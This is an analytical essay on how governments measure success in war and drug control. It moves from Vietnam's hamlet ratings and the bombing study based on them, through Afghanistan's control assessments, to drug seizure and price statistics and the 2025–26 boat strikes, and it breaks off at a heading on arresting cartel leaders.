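The arithmetic was more precise than its inputs. To estimate how often a certain answer would apply to a hamlet rated A, the designers surveyed military field officers, threw out the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. The officers had disagreed widely.

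### Biases in the ratings

Advisers graded districts whose progress was partly their own responsibility. David Donovan, who watched the survey being collected during his tour in Vietnam, wrote in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers rushed it or handed it to subordinates, and that they raised their answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, and they point out that scores tended to fall during the years they studied. Falling scores don't rule out inflation, though, since inflated scores can also fall. The probabilities behind the grades were classified, so it was hard for an adviser to tell which answers would move a hamlet from C to B, but he could still raise all of them.

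The survey also left out hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled outright, about 3 per cent of the monthly observations. The average over the remaining hamlets could therefore improve when the Viet Cong took over a poorly rated one.

Daddis cites the historian Charles MacDonald, who thought counts of pacified hamlets gave "some but no certain indication of progress". In a later book Daddis blamed the users of the hamlet data more than the collectors, because officials relied on summary statistics without asking what they implied about policy. Robert Komer, who ran the agency that collected the ratings, came close to agreeing when he wrote in 1970 that making full use of them might have to be left to academics.

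### What the rounding revealed about bombing

American air planners used the grades. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and corps commanders planned most strikes in advance from a quota. They considered each hamlet's security, among other factors, and their printouts showed it as a single whole number. Two hamlets with almost identical conditions could therefore be rounded to different grades, which made one look less secure than the other.

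Dell and Querubin realised that the rounding had created an accidental experiment. The computer had never printed or saved the unrounded scores, but the answers survived on tapes subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM, and the probability tables turned up in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. The economists used both to recompute the scores, then compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it.

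In the next quarter, hamlets that scored just below the line between two grades had strikes near inhabited areas in a larger share of months than hamlets just above it. The difference was 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28 per cent, and it averaged 4.4 points until the American withdrawal. The two groups had been alike before the grading, and afterwards they received similar numbers of ground troops, naval attacks and aid teams. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them out, and hamlets just below a line were not bombed more. So the grades probably caused the extra bombing.

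Hamlets that received more bombs became more hostile to the government. The table gives the estimated effect of the average amount of bombing, which was strikes in about a quarter of all months, compared with no bombing.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 |
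| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Viet Cong extorting money from residents | 27% | +23 |
| All seats on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Local government collecting taxes regularly | 70% | −25 |
| Children with access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

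The guerrilla squads matter most here because their members were part-time fighters from the village itself, so a rise in their number means that local people had joined. A rise in regular troops might only mean that the Viet Cong had moved them. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing the countryside drove peasants into the cities. Some American strategists had argued that it would, and that the government could control them there. Dell and Querubin also found little effect on neighbouring villages, mostly in the same direction as in the bombed ones.

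The grading system made the problem worse. Bombing lowered a hamlet's security, which lowered its next score, which made further bombing more likely.

These figures are less precise than they look. The rounding lines changed bombing by only a few points, and Dell and Querubin scaled the resulting differences up roughly sixfold to match the average level of bombing. The estimate for guerrilla squads, 27 points, has a standard error of about 11. The results also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade, not to important targets that they would have bombed anyway from detailed intelligence.

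The more serious worry is that advisers might have reported more Viet Cong activity after a strike to justify it. Several checks count against this. From 1970, the Americans and South Vietnamese ran a separate opinion survey, in which Vietnamese interviewers questioned 15 randomly chosen people in each of six random hamlets per province every month. Residents of hamlets just below a line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police and local officials. The armed forces' records show more American operations near the bombed hamlets in later years, as expected if security there had worsened. South Vietnamese officials also continued the hamlet survey for a year after the American advisers left, with similar results.

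A second comparison used the boundary between two military regions. The Marines ran the northern region, where they put small units into villages and built schools and clinics. The army ran the southern one and relied on heavy firepower and large search operations. Among hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side had better schooling and health care and fewer Viet Cong attacks. They were also less likely to have armed Viet Cong present. The Viet Cong's political organisation was equally active on both sides. People in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say that they liked Americans, but the survey covered so few hamlets near the boundary that this figure includes hamlets up to 100 kilometres away. The two services differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding.

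The hamlet survey was hasty, probably flattering and built on guessed probabilities, but researchers could still use it more than 40 years later to show that bombing was a failing tactic. This was possible because advisers had asked the same questions everywhere, every quarter, and somebody had kept the individual answers as well as the grades. If advisers were equally careless with hamlets on both sides of a rounding line, their errors largely cancelled out when those hamlets were compared. Planners at the time received the same information as a list of letter grades, on which a hamlet that bombing had turned against the government looked like any other dangerous hamlet.

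### Tips, truck fares and where officials sleep

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders again fought insurgents with no front line, and many again reported their own activity. *Measuring Success* (2012), a review of ten years in Afghanistan by the American Security Project, a think tank, criticized the NATO-led coalition for keeping a running tally of operations. The coalition counted dead insurgents, the community meetings it hosted and the soldiers who finished basic training, but did much less to find out which side Afghans expected to win.

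David Kilcullen, a former Australian infantry officer who advised the American commanders in both wars, had proposed an alternative in a 2009 paper for the coalition in Kabul. "Organizations manage what they measure," he argued, so changing what units had to report was one way to change what they did. The journalist Tom Ricks summarised the paper in *Measuring Effects in COIN* (2010). COIN is the military abbreviation for counterinsurgency.

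Kilcullen wanted commanders to stop relying on body counts, any measure of money or effort spent, and the number of attacks against coalition troops. A district may have few attacks because the insurgents already run it. He was also wary of judging a road by whether military vehicles could use it. Ricks had seen this mistake in Iraq, where officers rated a route "green" because their armoured Humvees generally got through, even though this didn't show whether Iraqis could use it safely in ordinary cars.

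His replacements mostly recorded choices that Afghans made for their own reasons:

- **Tips.** How many people volunteer information, and how much of it proves accurate? A related measure compares the roadside bombs that residents report with those that troops find for themselves.
- **Prices.** Truckers charge more for dangerous roads and for roads where officials demand bribes. The price of vegetables from outside the district rises for the same reasons.
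- **Where officials sleep.** Many Afghan officials did not spend the night in the districts they governed, either because they feared for their lives or because residents saw them as outsiders.
- **Courts and taxes.** Do people take disputes to the government's courts or the Taliban's, and which side do they pay?

These indicators are less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than a body count. A colonel can order more patrols, but he can't easily order truckers to lower their fares, and a trucker who misjudges the risk may lose his truck. The indicators are still ambiguous. Fares can fall because a police chief stopped taking bribes rather than because the insurgents left, and a bad harvest can raise the price of vegetables. Kilcullen therefore read them in combination. Low violence suggests a secure district if there are many accurate tips, but insurgent control if there are hardly any.

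He also warned that the enemy could manipulate any indicator the coalition published widely. For example, if insurgents know that a Washington newspaper prints the price of onions in Kandahar, they have a reason to stop onion trucks.

The October 2011 edition of the Brookings Institution's Afghanistan Index, a regular collection of war statistics, listed his indicators in the same section as counts of detainees and of armoured vehicles issued to the Afghan army and police.

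### Can local judgements be added up?

Many people agreed that the coalition measured the wrong things but disagreed about what to do. Some wanted fewer and simpler numbers. An editorial in The Washington Times (2009) warned against repeating the hamlet survey, which it said had recorded 77 measures per hamlet every month, and proposed a plain test. Under this test, troops have cleared a town if they are in it and nobody shoots at them. They are holding it if they can stay the night, and rebuilding has begun if they can move about safely among the people every day.

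Anyone can apply this test, but it fails in the districts that worried Kilcullen, where nobody shoots because the insurgents have no need to. The editorial's own example from Iraq also weakened its proposal. Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province joined the Americans against al-Qaeda, and the editorial attributed this turnaround to persuading them that they had interests in common. No simple measure of cleared towns would have detected that in advance.

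Others objected to adding up the numbers at all. Connable (2012) studied Vietnam and Afghanistan for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military. He concluded in *Embracing the Fog of War* that counterinsurgency is too unpredictable for centralised, quantitative assessment. According to RAND's summary (Small Wars Journal, 2012), the fault was an overreliance on aggregated data. Connable proposed "contextual assessment", which keeps local knowledge attached to the information as it moves up the chain of command.

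Adding up attack counts across districts can hide who controls each one. Suppose insurgents make 20 attacks a month in each of two districts, and a year later they make five in each. In the first, the army has driven them out. In the second, they have driven out the police and have nobody left to attack. A chart at headquarters correctly shows that attacks have fallen by 75 per cent, from 40 to 10. People in the districts could tell the two situations apart, but what they know is lost as soon as the counts are added.

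However, local judgement has the weaknesses that led the Americans to revise the hamlet survey. In 1967 each adviser applied his own standard for a B rating. An officer's career may depend on the narrative he writes about his district, and a general cannot easily compare 400 narratives or check them against last year's. Researchers could not have found the effect of the bombing from such narratives.

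Kilcullen took a position between the two. He wanted a common core of indicators and a consistent method so that analysts could follow trends, but he wanted each unit to decide what was driving the violence in its district. A unit would list every local grievance, then keep only those that caused violence, that insurgents exploited and that the coalition could help fix within about two years. That usually left two or three problems. The unit then checked its activities against them and often found that much of its effort had gone into something else.

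The choice depends partly on who will use the assessment. A review of Connable's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, points out that assessments both show taxpayers how a war is going and guide commanders on what to do next. A commander deciding what to do in one valley needs the context and can do without a national average, but a legislature voting money for the war needs that average. Campbell, O'Hanlon and Shapiro noted in a Brookings chapter that insurgents only have to show they can fight on until their opponents' voters lose patience. A government fighting them has to keep demonstrating progress.

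### Afghanistan's missing map

From 2015 the inspector general whom Congress had appointed to oversee reconstruction spending in Afghanistan regularly published an official measure of control. The NATO mission, by then called Resolute Support, had its regional commands assess each of the country's 407 districts. The commands decided whether the government or the insurgents controlled or influenced a district, or whether the two sides were contesting it, a member of the inspector general's staff explained in the podcast *Operation Oversight*. The mission then added up the districts, population and area in each category.

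The government's share of districts fell from 72 per cent in November 2015 to 54 per cent in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point*. The mission produced no assessments after 22 October 2018. In March 2019 it confirmed in writing that it had stopped, saying the data were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander.

According to the inspector general's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019), the Defense Department argued that the models behind the figures were uncertain and the assessments partly subjective. It also said the assessments did not indicate whether American strategy was working, since the aim was now to end the war on favourable terms through talks with the Taliban. Long War Journal (2019) described this as moving the goalposts.

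Some of the department's criticisms were fair, but the mission had itself made the assessments more subjective in 2017, when it began to base them on the opinions of its regional commanders and called this a methodological improvement. That November its commander made it a strategic priority to bring 80 per cent of the population under government control by the end of 2019. In late January 2019, after the last assessment, the mission was still citing the lack of change in the figures as evidence of a stalemate, which it considered a necessary condition for a settlement. The mission had therefore treated the data as good enough to set a target and to support an argument for negotiation until it no longer expected to meet the target.

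John Sopko, the inspector general, accepted that the data had limits but complained that no other unclassified figure from the mission had consistently tracked security on the ground. The command had already restricted casualty figures for Afghan forces and assessments of their performance, mostly since October 2017. Sopko told reporters that "everybody in Afghanistan knows" who controls which district and that only American taxpayers do not (Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent*).

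The few remaining measures looked bad. Enemy attacks averaged 2,082 a month from November 2018 to January 2019, 19 per cent more than in the previous reporting period, although fighting usually slows in winter. Afghan forces suffered about 31 per cent more casualties from December to February than in the same months a year earlier. But attack counts have the weakness Kilcullen had described, and Afghan units did not always report attacks that hurt nobody.

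In 2021, as the last American troops left, the Taliban overran most of the country in a few months. Many government units surrendered or went home with little fighting, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. The public had gone almost three years without an official map of control.

The map probably would not have predicted the speed of the collapse. The government's share of districts had declined slowly to 54 per cent, which did not suggest that it was about to fall, and the assessments described districts that Afghan forces held with American aircraft, money and advisers. In January 2019 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, expected neither side to gain a strategic advantage that year "even if Coalition support remains at current levels". The map could not show what would happen without that support. The hamlet grades had the same limitation, because for most of the years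 they were recorded the Americans were still in South Vietnam, which fell two years after they left.

Afghans' expectations about the outcome of the war probably mattered more in 2021 than who held a district that spring. A soldier who thinks his government will lose has little reason to die for it, and once enough soldiers think so, it will lose. An opinion survey might have detected some of this, as could Kilcullen's question about where officials slept. Neither would have predicted when the government would fall, but both give some evidence of whether a government can survive without foreign help, which a count of the districts it controls does not.

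## Drug seizures and street prices, from the 1980s to 2026

A drug-control agency has one advantage over an army fighting insurgents, because its opponent sells a product with a price. If enforcement makes cocaine scarce, dealers should charge more for it or dilute it. The US government's price figures go back to 1981, yet officials still announce their results mainly in tonnes seized.

### A share of an unknown total

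Drug seizures can rise even when customs officers find a smaller share of what traffickers ship. Suppose traffickers ship 1,000 tonnes of cocaine in a year and officers seize 10 per cent of it, so 900 tonnes get through. The next year traffickers ship 2,000 tonnes and officers seize 8 per cent. Seizures rise 60 per cent, from 100 to 160 tonnes, but the amount that gets through more than doubles, to 1,840 tonnes.

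The detection identity also applies to drug seizures, with tonnes in place of guerrillas. Peter Reuter, an economist who has studied drug markets since the 1980s, warned that seizures are hard to interpret without knowing the total flow, according to Aziani's survey of his work, *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (2026).

Congress requires the US Department of Homeland Security to publish a "seizure rate" for drugs at ports of entry (official land crossings, seaports and airports). The department calculates it by dividing the amount seized in one year by the average for the previous five years. If traffic doubles and officers find the same share of it, the "rate" roughly doubles. In a 2023 report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction*, the department acknowledged that "the measure does not describe the rate at which illicit drugs are seized" and classed it as an output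 metric, a measure of activity.

The same report also gives a "seizure effectiveness rate" for cocaine, which does compare seizures with an estimate of the flow. The rate was 2.98 per cent in 2021, up from an average of 2.69 per cent over the previous five years. But the estimated flow had risen by 10 per cent to 1,174 tonnes, so about 100 tonnes more cocaine got past the ports than in an average year of that period. The rate also doesn't match its definition, which covers only land crossings. Officers seized 10.7 tonnes there in 2021, or 0.9 per cent of the estimated flow. The published 2.98 per cent is the 35 tonnes seized at all ports divided by the flow to the whole country.

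The flow estimate is also uncertain. Analysts start with their estimate of how much cocaine left South America for the United States, then subtract known seizures, consumption along the way and shipments that went elsewhere.

Dividing seizures by estimated production can badly overstate the share of cocaine intercepted, as world figures for 2010 show. Countries reported seizing 694 tonnes that year, and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that the world had made between 788 and 1,060 tonnes. Taken literally, these figures would mean that police and customs had seized between 65 and 88 per cent of the cocaine produced. UNODC explained that production estimates assume pure cocaine, while seized cocaine contains cutting agents and moisture. Two agencies that cooperate on a large seizure at sea may also both report it. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) still warns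 of double counting within countries in its *Statistical Bulletin 2026* (2026), though it thinks they usually avoid it.

Seizure totals can be informative when other evidence agrees with them. UNODC noted in 2012 that American cocaine seizures had been falling since 2005 and that cocaine use had then fallen too, so the drop in seizures probably reflected a smaller supply. In Western and Central Europe, seizures fell by about half after 2006 while cocaine use stayed level. Seizures there probably fell because traffickers had moved cocaine from ordinary vessels into shipping containers, where it was harder to find.

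### Fentanyl, a success when seizures rise and when they fall

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that about two milligrams can kill someone who is not used to it. American officials have treated both rises and falls in the amount seized as good news, and both as bad news. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes drug prohibition, collected these claims in *Pam Bondi's Absurd Claim About Fentanyl Overdoses* and in a second article in February 2026.

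| Period | Fentanyl seized | How politicians presented it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | Border seizures rose from 7,330 pounds to more than 25,000 | Donald Trump, December 2024: drugs were "pouring in" under his predecessor |
| First 100 days of Trump's second term, 2025 | 3,400 kilograms | Attorney General Pam Bondi: the seizures had saved 258 million lives |
| 2024 to 2025 | Border seizures fell by about 48 per cent | Trump, February 2026: the flow was down "a record 56 percent" |

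Trump put the reduction at 30 per cent a week before he put it at 56 per cent. Bondi's figure equals about three-quarters of the US population. She assumed that every potentially lethal dose would otherwise have killed a different person. Reason calculated that, by the same logic, the Biden administration would have saved 860 million Americans in 2023.

In the early 1970s officials estimated that New York City had 200,000 heroin addicts who each needed $30 a day. Reuter observed that these addicts would have had to steal about ten times the value of all the property reported stolen in the city. According to Aziani, the estimate stayed in circulation because agencies needed a big problem more than an accurate figure.

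Evidence other than seizures does suggest that less fentanyl was coming in, but it also implies that the decline began before Trump took office.

### Why traffickers can afford to lose drugs

Reuter treated the drug trade as a business. His best-known argument, developed with Mark Kleiman in 1986, is that seizures near the source cost traffickers little because cocaine is cheap there. A kilogram is worth about $2,200 at its point of origin and about $29,000 in the United States, according to *Bad Idea*, a 2021 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Most of the difference pays people for risking prison, robbery and violence along the way.

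Traffickers who expect to lose a share *s* of their cocaine can ship extra to make up for it:

amount shipped = amount delivered ÷ (1 − *s*)

If officers find 10 per cent of the drugs shipped, traffickers who want to deliver 900 tonnes ship 1,000 and lose 100. If officers double their detection rate to 20 per cent, traffickers ship 1,125 tonnes, lose 225 and still deliver 900, so seizures more than double without reducing the supply to users. At $2,200 a kilogram, the extra losses add about $300 to the cost of each kilogram delivered, or 1 per cent of its American value. Reuter and Kleiman called this kind of interdiction a "stochastic tax", which falls on shipments at random.

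Better interdiction can therefore increase cocaine production. Reuter and colleagues raised this possibility in a 1988 RAND study. An appendix showed that it depends on how strongly buyers react to price and how easily growers can expand, and too little was known about either at the time to say whether it would happen. Later research has mostly supported the idea that growers and traffickers produce more to cover their losses.

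The argument also depends on how dealers pass on higher costs. Suppose the export price doubles from $1,500 to $3,000 a kilogram. If each dealer adds a fixed sum for his own costs and risks, the retail price rises by $1,500 a kilogram, a small percentage increase. If each dealer adds a percentage instead, the retail price doubles. Aziani describes actual pricing as roughly additive.

When the price rises, heavy users also cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the increase. If the price rises by 20 per cent and sales fall by 10 per cent, dealers take in 8 per cent more money, though much of it only compensates them for greater danger.

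This undermines the "street value" in press releases, which prices a seized load as though dealers had already sold it in an American city. The Navy valued 497 kilograms seized by the USS *Sioux City* at $20.7 million. The CSIS commentary put the traffickers' real loss at about $1 million and estimated that operating the ship for a week would have cost $1.3 million. Other recent announcements used prices from $30,000 to $70,000 a kilogram, so the choice of price alone could more than double the announced value of a seizure.

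Enforcement does affect price. Prohibition is the reason a kilogram worth $2,200 in the Andes sells for so much more abroad. Reuter's claim is that additional enforcement adds little to the price and may add a good deal to the violence. The claim is weaker where traffickers depend on something they can't replace cheaply.

### The price of a pure gram

Street dealers often keep the price of a bag constant and change what is in it, so the useful figure is the price of the pure drug:

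price per pure gram = price paid ÷ (weight in grams × purity)

If a gram costs $100 and is half cocaine, a pure gram costs $200. If a gram still costs $100 a year later but is only a quarter cocaine, the pure price has doubled to $400. A survey of what users paid would have shown no change.

In the United States, most of the data come from undercover purchases by agents and informants of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A laboratory weighs and tests the drugs. Analysts compare purchases of similar size, because larger amounts cost less per gram. Buyers can't test what they are paying for, so analysts usually relate the price to the purity a buyer would expect at that time and place rather than to the purity of one bag.

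Purity-adjusted price measures an effect on the market, and an agency would find it hard to fake for long. But agents buy drugs to build criminal cases rather than to sample a market, so a change in their targets can look like a change in price. In *Should the DEA's STRIDE Data Be Used for Economic Analyses of Markets for Illegal Drugs?* (2001), the economist Joel Horowitz compared cocaine purchases in Washington by the DEA and by the city's police and found that the two sets implied different prices. Arkes and colleagues, including Reuter, replied in *Why the DEA STRIDE Data Are Still Useful for Understanding Drug Markets* (2008) that the data do track the market if analysts handle purchase size and purity properly.

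Price is also ambiguous in a more basic way, because it responds to demand as well as supply. If fewer people want cocaine, its price and use will both fall, whereas if less cocaine arrives, the price will rise and use will fall. Analysts therefore need some measure of use alongside the price.

### What happened to prices after 1990

Werb, Kerr and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the impact of drug law enforcement on illegal drug supply*, searched for government monitoring systems with at least ten years of data on price, purity or seizures. They found seven and tested the trends from 1990 onwards.

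| Market | Period | Change in price after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| US heroin | 1990–2007 | −81% |
| US cocaine | 1990–2007 | −80% |
| US cannabis | 1990–2007 | −86% |
| European opiates | 1990–2009 | −74% |
| European cocaine | 1990–2009 | −51% |
| Australian heroin | 2000–2010 | −49% |
| Australian cocaine | 2000–2010 | −14% |
| Australian cannabis | 2000–2010 | −49% |

The American prices are also adjusted for purity. Over the same years, heroin purity rose by 60 per cent, cocaine purity by 11 per cent and cannabis potency by 161 per cent, though only the cannabis trend was statistically significant. The fall in Australian cocaine prices could also have been due to chance.

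Werb and colleagues concluded that efforts to control the drug market through law enforcement were failing. Their data show that decades of growing enforcement did not make these drugs scarcer, but not what prices would have been with less enforcement. Falling demand may explain part of the decline in prices. They also summarised seizures as generally increasing, although the DEA's cocaine seizures fell by 49 per cent between 1990 and 2010, and cocaine seizures in the Andean countries that grow coca fell by 81 per cent between 1990 and 2007.

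More recent figures for cocaine show the same pattern. According to UNODC, production rose by 75 per cent between 2010 and 2020 and the quantity seized by 125 per cent. UNODC inferred that the share intercepted had probably risen, but not by enough to reduce the amount left for users. Its *World Drug Report 2025* estimated production at 3,708 tonnes in 2023, about a third more than in 2022, and reported record seizures of 2,275 tonnes. It estimated that there were 25 million users, up from 17 million ten years earlier. European Union countries seized 419 tonnes in 2023, the seventh annual record in a row, according to the *European Drug Report 2025*. Over those years, cocaine in Europe generally became purer without becoming more expensive.

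### Three times when supply fell

The street price is useful as a measure of success only if it can change. It has changed several times, and researchers have studied some of those changes closely.

In May 1995 the DEA shut down two American companies that appeared to supply more than half of the chemicals used nationally to make methamphetamine. They sold ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs: Methamphetamine, Public Health, and Crime*, examined monthly records, many from California, from before and after the shutdown.

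The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Hospitals, clinics and undercover agents collect their figures separately, so a sudden change in all of them is hard to explain except by a shortage. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially.

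The shortage was brief. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18, as producers found other sources of the chemicals. Reuter's stochastic tax does not describe this case well, because the DEA had disrupted a part of the business that took traffickers a year or two to replace.

The second shortage lasted longer. Around 2006 Colombia began shifting effort from destroying coca bushes to finding laboratories and finished cocaine, which cost traffickers more to lose. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, estimated that the cocaine left after seizures fell from roughly 520 tonnes in 2006 to roughly 200 in 2009. The DEA reported that the US price of a pure gram rose from about $99 in January 2007 to $174 in September 2009, while average purity fell from 67 to 46 per cent. American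 cocaine use dropped sharply in the same period. A higher price and lower use suggest that supply had fallen. The American series used by Werb and colleagues ends in 2007, so it misses almost all of this shortage.

Castillo and colleagues mainly studied how the shortage affected Mexico, through which most of the cocaine passed. To isolate this effect, they used monthly changes in Colombian seizures, which had little to do with events in any one Mexican town. Killings in Mexico rose when Colombian seizures were high, especially near the US border and where several cartels competed. They attributed between 10 and 14 per cent of the increase in Mexican violence from 2006 to 2009 to the shrinking supply. They argued that scarce cocaine brought in more money in total, which gave cartels more to fight over.

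Colombian seizures were probably not the only cause of the higher American price. Mexico began using its army against the cartels in December 2006, which may have disrupted the same shipments, and estimates of Colombian production are uncertain. The monthly comparison is stronger evidence about the violence than about the price. The gains also faded, and Colombia's coca fields grew from about 48,000 hectares in 2013 to 253,000 in 2023, by UNODC's measurements.

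The latest case is still in dispute. Deaths from fentanyl in the United States fell by an estimated 35 per cent in 2024. According to *Reason*, they fell from more than 56,000 in the year to September 2024 to about 40,000 in the year to September 2025. *Did the Illicit Fentanyl Trade Experience a Supply Shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Vangelov and colleagues, including Reuter, argued that the drug had become scarcer, possibly because the Chinese government had acted against the trade in the chemicals used to make it.

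The average purity of fentanyl powder seized in the United States fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to about 11 per cent by the end of 2024, and Reddit users complained of a shortage. Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time as in the United States. Canada has its own producers and different drug policies, so a cause shared by both countries would most likely lie further up the supply chain.

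Other researchers give more weight to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, to better access to treatment, and to the possibility that many of the people most at risk had already died. Each could lower the number of deaths, but none readily explains why the powder became weaker, though dealers were also adding veterinary sedatives and other cheap substances, perhaps for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Deaths also began falling at different times in different places, whereas a single shock to the whole supply would be expected to lower them everywhere at once. There is good evidence of a shortage but much less evidence of its cause, and nobody yet knows how long the shortage will last.

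If Vangelov and colleagues are right, American border seizures fell during what may have been the largest reduction in the fentanyl supply on record. In that case, Trump was probably right that less fentanyl was entering the country. His tariffs can't have started the trend, because purity, deaths and seizures were all falling before the tariffs took effect.

### The strikes on boats since September 2025

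On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs. It has since hit others there and in the eastern Pacific in Operation Southern Spear. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites a UPI count of 73 disclosed attacks as of 30 November 2026. Another on 5 December brought the dead to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike* (2026), by the advocacy group StoptheDrugWar.org, puts the toll at 251, including 23 people who survived the initial blasts but were never found.

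These are activity measures, and it is unclear what activity they count. Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, called the six people killed in the November strike "narco-terrorists" but did not name them or say whether the boat had carried any drugs. Some families of people killed in earlier strikes say the dead were fishermen. Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes amount to the crime against humanity of murder. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels.

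Southern Command assesses the operation's effect but won't publish its measures, and the mission statement is classified. According to The Center Square, a news service, Trump has said that the strikes cut maritime trafficking by up to 98 per cent and that each one saves 25,000 lives. At that rate, 73 strikes would have saved 1.8 million people, but overdoses of all drugs killed somewhat more than 100,000 people a year in the United States at their peak. The White House's drug strategy dates the fall in overdose deaths from late 2023, almost two years before the first strike. The strikes mainly affect cocaine, while most fentanyl enters over the land border with Mexico.

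Seapower Magazine's *Officials Provide Update on Operation Southern Spear 1 Year After its Launch* (2026) reports more modest figures that an official gave at a briefing in September 2026. "Illicit maritime activity" had fallen by 65 per cent in the western Caribbean, 60 per cent in the eastern Caribbean and nearly 50 per cent in key areas of the eastern Pacific. These figures come closer to measuring the campaign's effect than a count of boats does. But if they are based on the suspicious boats that American forces detect, a trafficker who moves to an unwatched route produces the same reduction as one who gives up.

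Traffickers do seem to have shifted to land routes through Central America and to hiding cocaine in container ships, according to experts cited in the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress. The seizure total in the same report is weak evidence either way. The Coast Guard, which still stops boats and arrests their crews, seized 36 per cent less in the six months to March 2026 than a year earlier, but it may have been looking less. It kept about two cutters a day in the area in the spring of 2026, against five in August and September 2025, although it says its interdiction work has not changed.

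From April to June 2026 the Coast Guard made 25 seizures totalling nearly 21 tons of cocaine, or about 0.8 tons each. If each of the 66 boats that Southern Command had hit by July carried that much, the strikes destroyed roughly 55 tons. That is around 5 per cent of ten months' traffic, based on Homeland Security's flow estimate for 2021. Replacing the cocaine at the source would cost somewhat over $100 million, while the command had committed $820.9 million to the operation by the end of June. The stochastic tax theory would predict almost no change in the American price.

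The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) disclosed a DEA assessment in July. Two months into the campaign, DEA analysts had found disrupted smuggling routes, higher cocaine prices and more drug-related violence. Prices then returned to their earlier level. "Price and availability have not been noticeably affected," the analysts wrote, in a passage quoted in Inland News Today's shortened version of the story. Traffickers had switched to larger boats and kept close to coastlines, where American forces are less likely to fire. Pentagon officials also told Congress in a closed briefing that cocaine's purity had not fallen.

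The lost cargo alone was too small to cause the first rise. Killing crews, rather than only seizing their cocaine, may have led some sailors to refuse to go to sea, or to ask for much more money, until traffickers found safer routes. The episode would then resemble the methamphetamine shortage of 1995, a real shock that wore off within months as traffickers reorganised.

A slower campaign could also explain why prices fell back. *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026), another StoptheDrugWar.org article, counts 123 deaths by the end of 2025, then only three in January 2026 and 12 in March. The military hit 19 boats from April to June, up from 12 in the previous three months. Public descriptions of the DEA's assessment give only an outline, without monthly prices, so outsiders can't see whether prices rose and fell with the strikes.

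The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, rejected the conclusion that the strikes had failed. He told the Post that criminal organisations have always adapted, that this "does not indicate the pressure is ineffective", and that the adaptation showed the military was imposing "systemic friction". General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, had used the same phrase before the Senate in March, when Senator Mark Kelly asked for evidence that the campaign was doing more than destroying boats and displacing routes. Donovan gave no measures of effectiveness but pointed to changes in traffickers' patterns. He also said the strikes were "probably not the most effective tool".

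Parnell has a point, because traffickers presumably used fast boats when they were cheaper or quicker than the alternatives, and forcing them onto other routes should cost them something. Andrés Martínez-Fernández of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the strikes closed an important Caribbean corridor and showed governments in the region that Washington was serious. A small extra cost might not show up in the street price. An extra $500 to move a kilogram would be less than 2 per cent of its American value, and the DEA's finding can't rule out an increase of that size.

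But Parnell's version of the reply fits any outcome. If boats disappear, the strikes have deterred traffickers, and if traffickers find another way, the strikes have caused friction. To be testable, the reply has to be a claim about traffickers' costs. Informants, intercepted calls and captured accounts can show what a trafficker pays to move a kilogram from Colombia to Mexico and what a boat's crew earns. If those payments are no higher than in August 2025, there is no friction. If they are higher but the cocaine arrives in the same quantity at the same price and purity, the friction exists but does not benefit Americans. If an official said in advance how large an increase he expected, and by when, his claim could be proved wrong, unlike Parnell's.

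The military stopped the strikes in late June 2026 to help with relief after earthquakes in Venezuela and to review its procedures, and resumed them in August under revised targeting rules. The pause may be an accidental test of the strikes, because the earthquakes had nothing to do with the cocaine market. If the strikes were making trafficking more expensive, freight charges and wholesale prices should have fallen during the pause and risen again afterwards, unless traffickers expected the pause to be short. Charges and prices that stayed flat throughout would be evidence against the Pentagon's claims.

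It is unclear whether anyone in government monitors the price, purity or availability of cocaine. The Office of National Drug Control Policy did not answer The Center Square's questions about whether it does. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that the Pentagon had not assessed the overall effectiveness of its counternarcotics work or set measurable outcomes for it. The Pentagon had still not acted on the resulting recommendations in 2026.

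## Arresting cartel leaders, 1992 to 2026

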